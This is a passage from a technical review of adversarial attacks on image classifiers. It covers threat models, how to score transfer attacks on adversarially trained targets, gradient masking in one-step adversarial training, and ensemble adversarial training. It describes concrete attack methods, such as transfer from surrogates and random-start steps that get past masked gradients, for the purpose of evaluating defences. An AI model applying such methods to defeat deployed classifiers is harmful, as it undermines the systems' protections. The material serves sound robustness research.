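The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, whose current edition is *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by criteria including the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Transferability has its own heading, next to white-box and black-box evasion attacks. In slides on adversarial machine learning, Vassilev divides attacker knowledge into white-box, grey-box and black-box.

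A reader can't tell from those three words alone whether the attacker knew about a defence. Eniser and colleagues, Dhaliwal and Shintre, and Alam and colleagues put the unaware attacker in three different categories. An author who uses NIST's terms for an attack on F′ should therefore also state what the attacker knew.

### What a threat model should state

A paper can use any of these labels safely if it also gives the facts behind them. For an attack on a hardened classifier, there are five:

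- **Access to the original weights.** The paper should say whether the attacker has F itself or only a model like it, and whether the defender fine-tuned F to make F′ or trained F′ separately.
- **Training data.** The attacker may have the defender's own training set, other data from the same distribution, or unrelated data.
- **Awareness of a defence.** The attacker may be unaware of any defence, suspect one, or know that it exists.
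- **Details of the defence.** For adversarial training, these include the attack used during training, its number of steps and its perturbation budget. The paper should also say whether the attacker has the weights of F′.
- **Queries to the target.** The paper should give the number of queries, say whether the target returns scores or only labels, and explain how the attacker uses them.

The last fact can affect the third, because an attacker who checks their examples on F and then sees most of them fail on F′ has good reason to suspect that the target isn't F. An attacker can stay unaware of the defence only if they ignore the target's answers or see very few of them.

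For the company that replaced F with F′, a complete threat model might read: "The attacker has the weights and training data of F. We fine-tuned F′ from F. The attacker doesn't know that F′ exists or how we trained it, and sends each picture to F′ once without using the answer."

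## How transfer to a robust classifier is measured

To measure transfer, a researcher picks a surrogate, a target, a set of labelled images and a perturbation budget, computes an adversarial example from each image on the surrogate, and runs the target once on each example. Researchers use at least four formulas to score the target's predictions, and several of these are called "attack success rate". On a robust target, the results can differ by a factor of four.

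### The procedure

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) allows no queries to the target and uses a single surrogate for each attack. Using one surrogate makes results easier to compare, although a real attacker could use several.

Because the threat model doesn't allow the attacker to query the target, researchers shouldn't use the target to tune the attack either. A researcher who tries five step sizes, scores each on the target, and reports the best has made a choice that the attacker could not have made. Researchers have to choose the settings using the surrogate, or a third model that stands in for the target.

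The same images should also be used for every surrogate and target. RobustBench uses a fixed set of 5,000 ImageNet photographs and publishes their identifiers. Fenaux and colleagues use the same set, and so does *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a comparison of black-box attacks on robust ImageNet models. Croce and colleagues found that the same model's clean accuracy on these images differed by up to 0.16 percentage points between versions of the PyTorch libraries, possibly because the versions resize images differently. That difference is tiny compared with the effect of a white-box attack, but some transfer attacks on robust models have effects of about this size.

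### One case, four numbers

A hypothetical target classifies 880 of 1,000 clean images correctly. Under a transfer attack, it gets 50 of those 880 wrong. Of the 120 images it originally got wrong, it gets 10 right, gives 15 a different wrong label, and gives 95 the same wrong label. It therefore gets 840 right in total under attack.

The attacker chose the perturbation to raise the surrogate's loss, so on the target it may act partly like random noise. Such noise sometimes pushes a misclassified picture back over the decision boundary, which could explain how an attack can correct 10 mistakes.

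| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target error | 160 wrong out of 1,000 | 16.0% |
| Excess error | 16.0% minus the clean error of 12.0% | 4.0 points |
| Success on originally correct images | 50 out of 880 | 5.7% |
| Changed predictions | 50 + 10 + 15 out of 1,000 | 7.5% |

Target error is the simplest of these measures, and *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) uses it as the success rate. It includes images that the target misclassifies even without an attack. In that paper's benchmark, a basic iterated version of FGSM, computed on an undefended ResNet-50, has a success rate of 39.7% against an adversarially trained network and 7.5% against an undefended vision transformer. This gap does not show that the adversarially trained network is easier to fool. Most of the 39.7% is probably clean error, since the five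 robust ImageNet models that Croce and colleagues listed in 2021 misclassified between 32% and 47% of clean images.

Excess error is the target error minus this baseline. Fenaux and colleagues report both, with the excess in brackets after the target error. They use "accuracy degradation" to mean the whole target error in their tables and sometimes the excess in their text. On defended CIFAR-10 models, their best attack from a defended surrogate causes 3.73 times as much excess error as their best from an undefended one, but only 1.74 times as much target error.

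However, excess error is a net figure. An attack that turned 100 correct answers wrong and 60 wrong answers right would also score 4.0 points. Excess error can be negative too. For a few of the weakest attacks that Fenaux and colleagues ran on ImageNet, the target's accuracy was up to 0.24 points higher on the attacked images than on the clean ones.

Success on originally correct images counts only correct predictions that the attack made wrong, so it comes closest to what most people would call a successful attack. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, counts changed predictions instead, which requires no true labels. But in the invented case, a third of these changes didn't turn a correct prediction into a wrong one.

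A paper's reported success rate may not follow its stated formula. Djilani and colleagues also define success as a changed prediction, but they probably counted only the images that the model had classified correctly. They report that AutoAttack succeeds 50.53% of the time against a robust ResNet-18. RobustBench lists that model at 52.92% clean accuracy and 25.32% robust accuracy, so AutoAttack causes errors on 27.6% of all images, or 52% of those originally classified correctly. The reported 50.53% is close to this and far from 74.7%, the model's total error rate under attack.

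### Why these choices matter more for robust targets

On an undefended target, the four measures are close enough to support the same conclusion. Suppose the target classifies 950 of 1,000 clean images correctly, and the attack makes it misclassify 900 of these and changes its prediction on 40 of the other 50 without correcting any. Target error is then 95.0%, excess error is 90.0 points, success on originally correct images is 94.7%, and changed predictions are 94.0%.

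A robust target usually has a higher clean error than an undefended one, and its error rises much less under attack, so the clean error can be larger than the increase the attack causes. The CIFAR-10 targets used by Fenaux and colleagues have an average clean error of 12.28% if defended and 5.98% if undefended. A table that reports error under attack without the clean error is therefore close to useless for the defended models.

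Measuring a small effect also requires enough images. If the attack makes b correct answers wrong and c wrong answers correct out of n images, the standard error of the excess error is √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n. With b = 50, c = 10 and n = 1,000, the excess error is 4 points and its standard error is 0.76 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2.5 to 5.5 points. The interval is this narrow only because the clean and attacked images come from the same 1,000 originals. With two separate sets of 1,000, it would be about 1 to 7 points. With the same proportions on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the margin of error would fall to about ±0.5 points.

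### Comparison with a white-box attack

An excess error of 4.0 points is easier to judge when compared with the damage from a white-box attack with the same budget. Suppose the white-box attack reduces the hypothetical target's correct answers by 320, to 560, while the transfer attack reduces them by 40. The transfer attack then does one eighth of the white-box damage. If the white-box attack had reduced them by only 80, the same transfer result would be half of the white-box damage, and keeping the weights secret would protect the classifier much less.

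Wang, Zheng and colleagues use a ratio of this kind, dividing the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate on the same target. Both rates must exclude clean errors. Otherwise, the ratio for the invented case is 16.0% divided by 44.0%, or 36%, because the same 120 mistakes appear in both figures. On originally correct images alone, it is 50 divided by 320, or 16%. The 10 repaired answers account for the remaining difference from one eighth.

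The ratio also depends on how strong the white-box attack is. For one model on the 2021 leaderboard, AutoAttack gave a robust accuracy of 18.50%, but when Croce and colleagues reran its Square Attack with 30 random restarts instead of one, it fell to 7.40%. Using the first figure would have made any transfer attack on this model look closer to the worst case than it was. A ratio above 1 means the white-box attack missed errors that the transfer attack found.

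### Which images belong in the count

Some researchers count an example only if it also fools the surrogate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021), for example, defines transfer as a perturbation changing both the surrogate's label and the target's. This is a narrower measure than those above because it covers only how often an example that works on one model also works on another.

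The transfer rate can be computed over all images or only over those on which the attack fools the surrogate. The choice makes little difference for an undefended surrogate, because a white-box attack fools it on nearly every image, but it can make a large difference for a robust one. Suppose an attack causes the target to misclassify 50 of 880 images, an unconditional rate of 5.7%. If the attack fools a robust surrogate on only 400 of those images, and 45 of the target's 50 errors are among them, the conditional rate is 45 out of 400, or 11.3%, about twice as high for the same set of errors. Comparing conditional rates can therefore favour a robust surrogate over an undefended one simply because its denominator is smaller. The conditional rate does suit an attacker who checks each image on the surrogate and sends the target only those that work.

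Wang, Zheng and colleagues instead keep only the images that every system in the comparison classifies correctly before the attack, so that no system's errors on clean images count as successful attacks. The drawback is that the set depends on which systems are compared. If three targets each classify 880 of 1,000 images correctly, the common set could contain anywhere from 640 to 880. The excluded images are ones that at least one model finds difficult, and these are probably easier to push across a decision boundary, so success rates on the common set may well understate how often the attack would succeed in ordinary use.

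### Several attacks on the same target

A researcher who runs more than one attack can average the results or take the worst result for each image. Suppose attack A makes 50 of the 880 correct answers wrong and attack B makes 45 wrong, with 30 in common. The average is 47.5, or 5.4%. Taking the worst result for each image gives 65, or 7.4%, because it counts every answer that either attack made wrong.

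Croce and colleagues cite Nicholas Carlini, who criticized DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, for reporting average rather than worst-case performance over several attacks. Adding a weak attack lowers the average error, even though the target is no safer. In the experiments of Fenaux and colleagues, for instance, nine attacks from undefended surrogates raise the error of defended CIFAR-10 models by an average of 2.54 points, while the best attack raises it by 4.61.

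But the worst result per image overstates the success of a transfer attacker who sends each image only once. They can't know whether A or B will work on an image without seeing the target's answers, so they have to choose one attack in advance. If they choose A, 5.7% is the better estimate. The 7.4% figure fits an attacker who can send both versions and needs only one to succeed.

Running AutoAttack on a surrogate doesn't solve this, because AutoAttack stops attacking an image as soon as one of its attacks fools the surrogate. A later attack might have produced an example that transferred better.

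### The attack budget and the training budget

The ratio of the attacker's budget to the one used in adversarial training shows whether an experiment tests the protection the defender trained for. If both budgets are 4/255, the ratio is 1. If the attacker uses 16/255 against the same classifier, the ratio is 4, and a high error rate doesn't contradict any claim the defender made. The ratio is only meaningful when both budgets use the same norm.

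Many transfer experiments use an ℓ∞ perturbation budget of 16/255, whereas RobustBench matches its budgets to those used in training. Carlini also criticized DEEPSEC for using budgets that were too large and that did not match those used in training.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues argue that a large budget also makes transfer hard to interpret. At 16/255, a perturbation may damage the image enough to confuse many models, even if they share no weakness. They therefore use 4/255 for their main untargeted test. At 16/255 they require a targeted attack, since general damage is unlikely to make a model choose one particular wrong label. They don't recommend targeted attacks at 4/255 as a main test, because most succeed almost 0% of the time.

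A simpler check is to measure the target's error under random noise, as Szegedy and colleagues did on MNIST in 2013. If noise of the same size as the perturbation raised the hypothetical target's error by 3 points, only 1 of the 4.0 points would be due to the perturbation's direction.

Testing at a larger perturbation budget than the one used in training can still be useful, since a real attacker doesn't have to stay within the training budget. The experiment then needs a white-box result at the same larger budget. Comparing transfer at 16/255 with AutoAttack at 4/255 would understate the value of keeping the weights secret.

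### What a matrix shows that one pair hides

Testing one surrogate against one target gives a single success rate, which could have several explanations. The matrix below uses invented success rates for images that were classified correctly before the attack.

| Surrogate | Undefended target | Robust target A | Robust target B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended 1 | 90% | 6% | 3% |
| Undefended 2 | 60% | 5% | 4% |
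| Robust | 25% | 16% | 5% |

The 90% in the first row rules out a badly implemented attack as the reason for the 6% against target A. The 16% further down the same column suggests that target A is less robust than the 6% alone would imply, but target B holds up against all three surrogates. The best surrogate for the undefended target also isn't the best one for target A. The average of all nine cells, about 24%, would hide these differences.

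*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) is a good model for such a table because it reports each target's clean error and white-box error next to the transfer results, along with the average for each surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* averages 32 pairs (4 surrogates and 8 targets) into each number. This makes the broad pattern easier to see, but readers can't tell from the average alone whether one unusual surrogate produced it.

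If the same models serve as surrogates and targets, the diagonal of the matrix contains white-box attacks, which would inflate any average that included them. Fenaux and colleagues avoid this by excluding their surrogates from the targets. The matrix also need not be symmetric, because examples from model X may fool model Y more often than examples from Y fool X.

The effect of architecture on transfer can also be mistaken for the effect of training. Wang, Zheng and colleagues therefore include pairs of models with the same architecture, where one is robust and the other isn't. Among their tests, these pairs most closely match an attack from F on F′ when the company has kept the original design.

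### Surrogates that differ only in their random initial weights

Even a full matrix usually includes only one trained copy of each surrogate. Because training starts from random weights, a second copy with the same architecture and data would be a different network and would yield different adversarial examples. Katzir and Elovici measured how much this matters for undefended networks.

In one study, researchers trained 102 VGG-19 networks on CIFAR-10, changing only the initial weights. Two served as surrogates and 100 as targets. From 100 test images, the researchers computed 10,000 adversarial examples on each surrogate, using the same attack settings for both. They then checked whether matching examples from the two surrogates had the same outcome on each target.

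For untargeted transfer, the two surrogates agreed 80% of the time, but most of this agreement came from examples that fooled none of the target models. When Katzir and Elovici excluded those examples, agreement fell to 27%. For targeted transfer, it fell from 82% to 14%.

The same effect would be stronger on a robust target, where most transfer attempts fail. Suppose attacks from two surrogates each succeed on 50 of the 880 images that the invented target classifies correctly, with 20 in common. Both surrogates have a success rate of 5.7%, and their outcomes agree on 820 images, or 93%. But of the 80 images on which at least one attack succeeds, both succeed on only 20, or 25%. So even when the success rate is stable across surrogates, it can be very uncertain whether an attack on a particular image will succeed.

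Katzir and Elovici conclude that an attacker can't predict whether a given example will transfer, and that transfer attacks are therefore little threat when the attacker can't risk failing. They give the example of someone trying to get past an airport's face recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success would be too low. The argument applies less to an attacker who can send thousands of pictures and needs only a few to work.

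Katzir and Elovici's own data also suggest that transfer is partly predictable. In a similar experiment on MNIST, they computed 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images and measured what share of 100 target networks each example fooled. The standard deviation of this share was 0.18 across all the examples but averaged only 0.02 among examples made from the same image, so some images were consistently easier to attack than others. An attacker could train several networks of their own and send only the examples that fool most of them, although this would help less if the target were a different kind of model. When Katzir and Elovici used random forests as targets, the correlation with the results on neural networks was only 0.24.

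One reason not to apply their percentages directly to F′ is that none of their models was adversarially trained. Another is that they used HopSkipJump, an attack that follows the surrogate's decision boundary and produces examples very close to it. Examples that only just fool the surrogate tend to transfer badly, so PGD examples that use the full perturbation budget might give more consistent results.

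Error bars in published tables may not cover variation between surrogates. Djilani and colleagues report standard deviations of 0.18 points or less for transfer attacks on three robust ResNets, and exactly 0.00 for an attack with no random element, so these figures seem to come mostly from repeating the attack on the same surrogate. To measure variation between surrogates, a researcher has to train several. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* comes closer by averaging some of its results over ten training sets.

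### Benchmarks and reporting standards

The main benchmarks for transfer attacks aim to compare attacks fairly. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (2023) implemented more than 30 attacks in one framework. In February 2026, Wang, Ge and colleagues extended the approach to more than 100 attacks, with the same default surrogate, budget and number of steps. Under these conditions, some newer methods failed to beat established baselines, which suggests that earlier papers had compared them unfairly.

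Such benchmarks are less suited to measuring how well a defence works. Djilani and colleagues reviewed tests of ten theories of why adversarial examples transfer, and found that five of the tests included no defended target. They proposed ImageNet at 4/255, with robust models from RobustBench, as the standard. Wang, Zheng and colleagues also recommended 4/255 in July 2026, five months after Wang, Ge and colleagues had used 16/255. So researchers still have no agreed budget, and results at 4/255 and 16/255 are not comparable.

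Until researchers agree on a measure, it is best to publish the counts. In the invented example, the target classified 880 of 1,000 clean images correctly. The attack made 50 correct answers wrong and 10 wrong answers correct, and changed 15 wrong answers to a different wrong label. A reader can calculate all four measures from these counts, and with the white-box result at the same budget can also calculate the share of possible damage. Papers should also state the training budget, report each attack's result separately, and give the spread over several independently trained surrogates.

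For a zero-knowledge adversary, the relevant result is the one for the attack that works best on F, even if another attack transfers to F′ twice as often.

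## Targets trained against one-step attacks, and what transfer reveals about them

White-box attacks usually cause more errors than transfer attacks because the attacker can use the target's own gradients. But transfer attacks can be more effective when the target was trained against one-step attacks. In the best-documented case, an ImageNet classifier, examples computed on undefended networks caused about three times as much excess error as examples computed with the target's own weights.

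### A defence that seemed to work

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, extended adversarial training from small datasets to ImageNet. They trained Inception v3 against Step-LL, a one-step targeted version of FGSM whose target is the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with adversarial versions. They drew a new ε for each image, up to 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale, because a network trained at one fixed ε resisted only that ε. They also tried training on multi-step examples, but the extra computation brought no benefit.

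The trained network labelled 77.6% of clean pictures correctly and 73.9% under Step-LL at ε = 16. An undefended copy scored 78.4% and 29.5%. But when Kurakin and colleagues repeated the attack for 20 steps, each of one level, the trained network's accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the undefended network's 0.7%.

Kurakin and colleagues still expected one-step adversarial training to help against attackers who lacked the weights. They generated adversarial examples on each of four undefended networks and tested them on the others. Of the FGSM examples that fooled the surrogate, 47–59% also fooled the target, compared with only 9–15% for the iterated version of Step-LL. So the attacks that broke the trained network rarely transferred, and the network seemed to resist the ones that did. They called this "indirect robustness" to black-box attacks.

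The argument had a gap because nobody had checked whether one-step examples from an undefended network would fool the trained one. The tests of the trained network used one-step examples computed with its own weights, and the transfer tests involved only undefended networks.

### The order reverses

*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports the missing test on Kurakin's network, using 10,000 images and a perturbation budget of 16/256. Step-LL generated all the adversarial examples in the table.

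| Model used to compute the examples | Target's error | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean pictures) | 22.0% | – |
| The target itself | 26.6% | 4.6 points |
| Undefended Inception ResNet v2 | 35.2% | 13.2 points |
| Undefended Inception v3 | 35.6% | 13.6 points |
| Undefended Inception v4 | 36.3% | 14.3 points |

The clean error comes from the full test set, so the excess figures are slightly approximate. The gap between the white-box attack and the weakest transfer attack is 8.6 points, more than ten times the sampling error. A second network, an Inception ResNet v2 trained in the same way, misclassified 21.4% of the images in the white-box attack and 30–31% of those transferred from undefended networks. On the undefended Inception v3, the white-box attack caused more errors than transfer, as is usual, at 69.6% compared with at most 43.8%.

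The undefended Inception v3 is the closest match to F in this experiment because it has the same architecture as the target, but it did no better as a surrogate than Inception v4. This result is weak evidence about fine-tuned targets, since Kurakin and colleagues switched to adversarial training after only 10,000 of about 150,000 updates.

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues found that transferred examples fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network 1.7 points more often than examples computed with its own weights, a difference that could have been a fluke. Tramèr and colleagues found much larger gaps, including on MNIST, where one of their networks misclassified 3.7% of FGSM examples computed with its own weights and 29.3% of those computed with an undefended network of a different design.

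### How training can make gradients misleading

One-step adversarial training replaces the inner maximization in the min-max problem with a single gradient step:

min_θ E[ L(θ, x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x, y)), y) ]

The weights θ appear in both the loss being reduced and the gradient that generates the example, so training can reduce the loss in two ways. It can make the network classify every picture within the budget correctly, as the defender intends, or it can change the gradient so that the attack produces a harmless picture, even though other pictures within the budget still fool the network.

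Suppose an attacker may change one colour value by 16 levels, and the loss is 3.0 at +16 and 0.2 at −16. If the loss rises steadily from −16 to +16, the gradient at the original picture is positive, so the attack goes to +16 and training lowers the loss there. Now suppose the loss dips slightly over the first two levels above the original value, then climbs to 3.0. The gradient is now negative, so the attack goes to −16, where the loss is already 0.2. The defender records a success, but the loss at +16 is still 3.0.

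Tramèr and colleagues call this outcome a degenerate minimum, a form of gradient masking, and they found several signs of it in Kurakin's network. Step-LL reached 19% of an iterative attack's loss on an undefended Inception v3, but only 7% on the trained network. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, fell from 0.13 to 0.02. The average size of the gradients grew from 0.10 to 0.17, so the loss near each picture was steep, but in directions that didn't help the attacker.

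Step-LL produced weaker adversarial examples on the adversarially trained Inception v3 than on the undefended one. Undefended Inception v4 misclassified 31.1% of the examples computed on the trained network, compared with 39.2% of those computed on the undefended network. If the trained network had only memorized what Step-LL examples look like, the examples computed on it should have fooled Inception v4 about as often as the others did.

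Tramèr and colleagues got past the dip by first moving every value by half the budget in a random direction, then computing the gradient there and using the other half for a Step-LL step. In the illustration, a random move to +8 lands beyond the dip, where the gradient points towards +16. This attack also computes only one gradient, but it raised the trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%. An attack with two gradient steps and no random start reached 58.3%, so a random first step was more useful than one that followed the gradient. On the trained Inception ResNet v2, the two-step attack did better (41.6% compared with 37.5%), so the masking there was probably less severe.

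A transfer attack instead avoids the dip by using the surrogate's gradient. The target's training can't distort that gradient because it doesn't depend on the target's weights. A direction that raises the surrogate's loss often raises the target's loss as well.

One comparison on MNIST supports this explanation. Tramèr and colleagues trained the same architecture with and without input dropout, which blanks out random pixels during training and so makes the adversarial examples more varied. Without dropout, the white-box FGSM error was 4.3% and the highest transfer error was 17.9%. With dropout, they were 11.6% and 8.9%, so the white-box attack was stronger, as is usual. But dropout helped the other architectures only slightly.

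Kurakin and colleagues had noticed a related oddity in a network trained with FGSM, which uses the correct label. The network labelled 87.0% of the adversarial pictures correctly at ε = 16, but only 76.6% of the clean ones. They called this label leaking and suggested that the perturbation revealed the correct label, since the effect vanished when they used attacks that didn't need the label. But *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even without true labels, and proposes that the gradient step sometimes lowers the loss. This happens in the illustration if the loss at −16 is below the loss at the original picture. Both explanations may be partly right.

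### Why extra knowledge seemed to hurt

Step-LL worked better against Kurakin's network when the attack was computed without the network's weights. This need not contradict Carlini and Wagner's order of testing, because that order compares attackers, who can choose the best of several attacks, and Step-LL is only one attack.

An adversary with perfect knowledge of Kurakin's network could cause an error rate of 26.6% with Step-LL, about 36% with examples transferred from an undefended network, 64.8% with a random first step, and 98.5% with 20 steps. Only the last two attacks beat transfer, both easily, so perfect knowledge gives the expected advantage once the adversary tries more than one method.

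### Ensemble adversarial training

The degenerate minimum is possible because the network being trained also generates its own adversarial examples. Tramèr and colleagues broke this link by taking some of the examples from other networks. Their method, ensemble adversarial training, works as follows:

1. The defender chooses a few undefended networks that have already finished training, and freezes their weights.
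2. For each batch, the defender picks at random either the network in training or one of the frozen networks.
3. The defender computes Step-LL examples on the chosen network and replaces half the batch with them.
4. The defender updates the network in training on the mixed batch, using the correct labels.

The new network can't weaken the examples from the frozen networks by changing its own gradients, so it has to learn to classify them correctly. The defender can also compute the frozen networks' gradients once, in advance, but Tramèr and colleagues' Inception v3 models still took 280 passes through the data, compared with 187 for Kurakin's.

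They then computed adversarial examples on three undefended networks that had not been used in training, using five attacks on each network and on the three combined. The last column below gives the highest error from any of these 20 attacks.

| Target | Clean error | White-box Step-LL | Strongest transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3, undefended | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| Inception v3, one-step training | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
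| Inception v3, ensemble with two frozen networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Inception v3, ensemble with three frozen networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |
| Inception ResNet v2, one-step training | 19.8% | 21.4% | 34.5% |
| Inception ResNet v2, ensemble with two frozen networks | 20.2% | 26.0% | 27.0% |

Ensemble training roughly halved the excess error from transfer, from 18.8 to about 10 points for Inception v3 and from 14.7 to 6.8 for Inception ResNet v2. Adding the third frozen network made little difference to transfer, so most of the benefit seems to come from using outside examples at all. On MNIST the method usually helped, but with a single frozen network, the highest transfer error for one of the four architectures rose from 32.5% to 38.6%.

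The frozen networks always included an undefended Inception v3, so for the Inception v3 targets, this amounts to training F′ on attacks computed on a model like F. Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks from a frozen network were not especially weak. They used an undefended Inception ResNet v2 as the surrogate, which had helped to train one of the two Inception v3 targets, and the results were similar to those from networks not used in training.

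Tramèr and colleagues also derived a bound on the error from future attacks. It is the sum of the error on the training attacks, a measure of how much the future attack differs from them, and terms that shrink with more data. The difference is small if networks have a similar order of robustness under both sets of attacks. The bound therefore guarantees little against an attacker with a very different kind of surrogate.

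The method did well in a competition at the 2017 NIPS machine learning conference, where attackers could not query the defences. The ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 came first of 70 entries in the first round, with 95.3% accuracy under attack and 97.9% on the clean pictures, which the organizers had chosen to be easy. Tramèr and colleagues then released the network, and most of the final entries built on it. The eventual winner, a denoising method, averaged 95.3% accuracy but fell to 11.8% under some attacks. The entry with the best worst-case accuracy, 53.6%, randomly perturbed each picture before passing it to the released network.

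### What multi-step attacks found

Tramèr and colleagues acknowledged that ensemble training did not protect against white-box attacks with several steps or a random start. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) reported that under targeted white-box attacks with up to ten steps and perturbations of up to 16/255, an ensemble-trained network labelled 1.3% of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 0.7% for an undefended network.

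Kannan and colleagues also found a much stronger transfer attack. They used a surrogate trained with their own defence, which combines multi-step adversarial training with training the network to give similar scores to a clean picture and its adversarial version. The attack cut the ensemble-trained Inception v3's accuracy to 47.1%, from a previous worst case of 66.6%. The surrogate didn't have to be very robust for this. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) later reduced a network trained with the same defence to 0.1% accuracy with an untargeted white-box attack at 16/255.

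Tramèr and colleagues claimed resistance to black-box attacks, and none of this contradicts that claim. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) dismisses much of the reported progress against white-box attacks as illusory but counts ensemble adversarial training as real progress against black-box ones. That judgement is fair for attackers who compute ordinary attacks on undefended surrogates, but Kannan and colleagues showed that it doesn't hold for every attacker who lacks the target's weights.

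### Transfer as a diagnostic

If a transfer attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box attack has missed adversarial examples that exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, include this among five signs of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks do better than multi-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures.
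- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

A one-step attack isn't a good way to check for the last sign. Kurakin's network seems to show it under Step-LL, with 73.5% accuracy at ε = 2 and 73.9% at ε = 16, but the undefended network's accuracy barely changed either (30.8% and 29.5%). Kurakin's network passes the first check, because 20 steps lowered its accuracy far more than one did. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) adds that a robust network shouldn't lose much accuracy when a multi-step attack replaces a reasonable one-step attack. Kurakin's network fails this check, since its accuracy fell from 73.9% to 1.5%.

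Athalye and colleagues used the transfer check on thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a string of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. The encoding changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient. The paper that introduced it combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under its own white-box attack at ε = 0.031. Adversarial examples made on an adversarially trained network without the encoding reduced the accuracy to 67%.

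That result showed that the white-box attack was too weak, but not by how much. Athalye and colleagues replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%. Under their attacks, the adversarially trained network from Mądry and colleagues, which had no encoding, kept 47% accuracy. The transfer attack had revealed the problem but overstated the defence's robust accuracy by at least 37 percentage points.

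Query attacks can serve the same purpose, since they also avoid the target's gradients. In AutoAttack, Square Attack can succeed on images where the three gradient-based attacks failed. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to test RobustBench models with attacks designed for each defence, especially when AutoAttack flags a possible overestimate of robustness.

However, a query attack outperforming a white-box attack doesn't prove gradient masking. *Square Attack* (2019) reports that its attack can match or beat white-box PGD even on standard adversarially trained networks, where PGD may need many restarts to find the same examples. The white-box attack may have had too few steps or a poor loss function. In either case, the researcher should strengthen the white-box attack until it does at least as well as the query attack.

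A model can be far from robust even when white-box attacks fool it more often than transfer attacks do, which is the normal order. The Inception v3 trained with three frozen networks had an error of 43.3% under white-box Step-LL and 33.4% under the strongest transfer attack, and Tramèr and colleagues found less gradient masking in it than in Kurakin's network. It also appears to be the network that Kannan and colleagues reduced to 1.3% accuracy, since they quote a transfer accuracy of 66.6%, which matches the 33.4% error. Its gradients had become more useful to an attacker, but nearly every image still had an adversarial example close to it.

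Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, see no justification for studying an attacker who is unaware of the defence. They call resistance to such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" that doesn't suggest the defence will withstand other attacks. They add that Carlini and Wagner used this zero-knowledge test only to show that some defences failed even against so weak an attacker, and that the pair now regret not having said so. Failing the test is still informative.

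### Weak "defended" targets in attack papers

Researchers developing new transfer attacks have also used ensemble-trained networks as targets. Results tables often list these networks as Inc-v3ens3, Inc-v3ens4 and IncRes-v2ens. Multi-step white-box attacks defeat them almost completely, so a heading such as "defended models" could easily mislead readers into thinking they are robust.

*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Global Momentum Initialization* (2022) is one example. It combines four undefended surrogates and reports an average success rate above 98.6%, which it compares to white-box performance. The seven targets are the three ensemble-trained networks and the four surrogates themselves, so if the average includes all seven, more than half of it is white-box. Even if the attack always succeeded on the surrogates, its average on the other three would still be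 about 97%, so it clearly defeats ensemble training. But a white-box attack would succeed almost as often on these targets, so the result doesn't show that the attack can fool a classifier that resists white-box attacks.

*Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) reports an average success rate of 82% against eight defences, using undefended surrogates and no knowledge of the defences. It concludes that current defences are "far from real security". That conclusion holds for the defences tested, but the result does not show that the attack would succeed as often against multi-step adversarial training.

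An attack at 16/255 goes well beyond what most RobustBench models were trained for, but it is fair to ensemble-trained networks, which were trained on perturbations of about this size. The weakness of ensemble-trained networks comes from the one-step examples used in training.

These papers don't show how common the practice was, or whether it continued after 2022. Attack researchers had a better example to follow in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019), which tested an ensemble-trained network and seven other ImageNet models using both white-box attacks and transfer from an undefended ResNet-152. A network trained with multi-step PGD was the most robust under the white-box attacks. Because both tests use the same targets, readers can judge how strong each defence was before interpreting its transfer results.

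*Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) shows how much the choice of target model can matter. It notes that ensemble-trained networks are inadequate against iterative attacks even in black-box tests, so it also tests models trained against three-step attacks. Targeted adversarial examples from four undefended networks failed to transfer to these models.

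## Attacks from an undefended surrogate on strongly trained targets

Adversarial examples computed on an undefended network rarely fool a classifier trained against multi-step attacks. Mądry and colleagues found this on small images in 2017. Researchers have since tried attacks designed to transfer on larger images and much larger networks, but success rates have stayed very low when the perturbations are no larger than those used in training.

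### The 2017 measurements

Mądry and colleagues attacked their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255 with adversarial examples from several models, including an undefended network of the same architecture called A_nat. An attacker who has only the original undefended model is in nearly the same position, although A_nat and the target came from separate training runs. The target classified 87.3% of clean images correctly.

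| Model used to compute the examples | Target's accuracy under FGSM | Target's accuracy under 7-step PGD |
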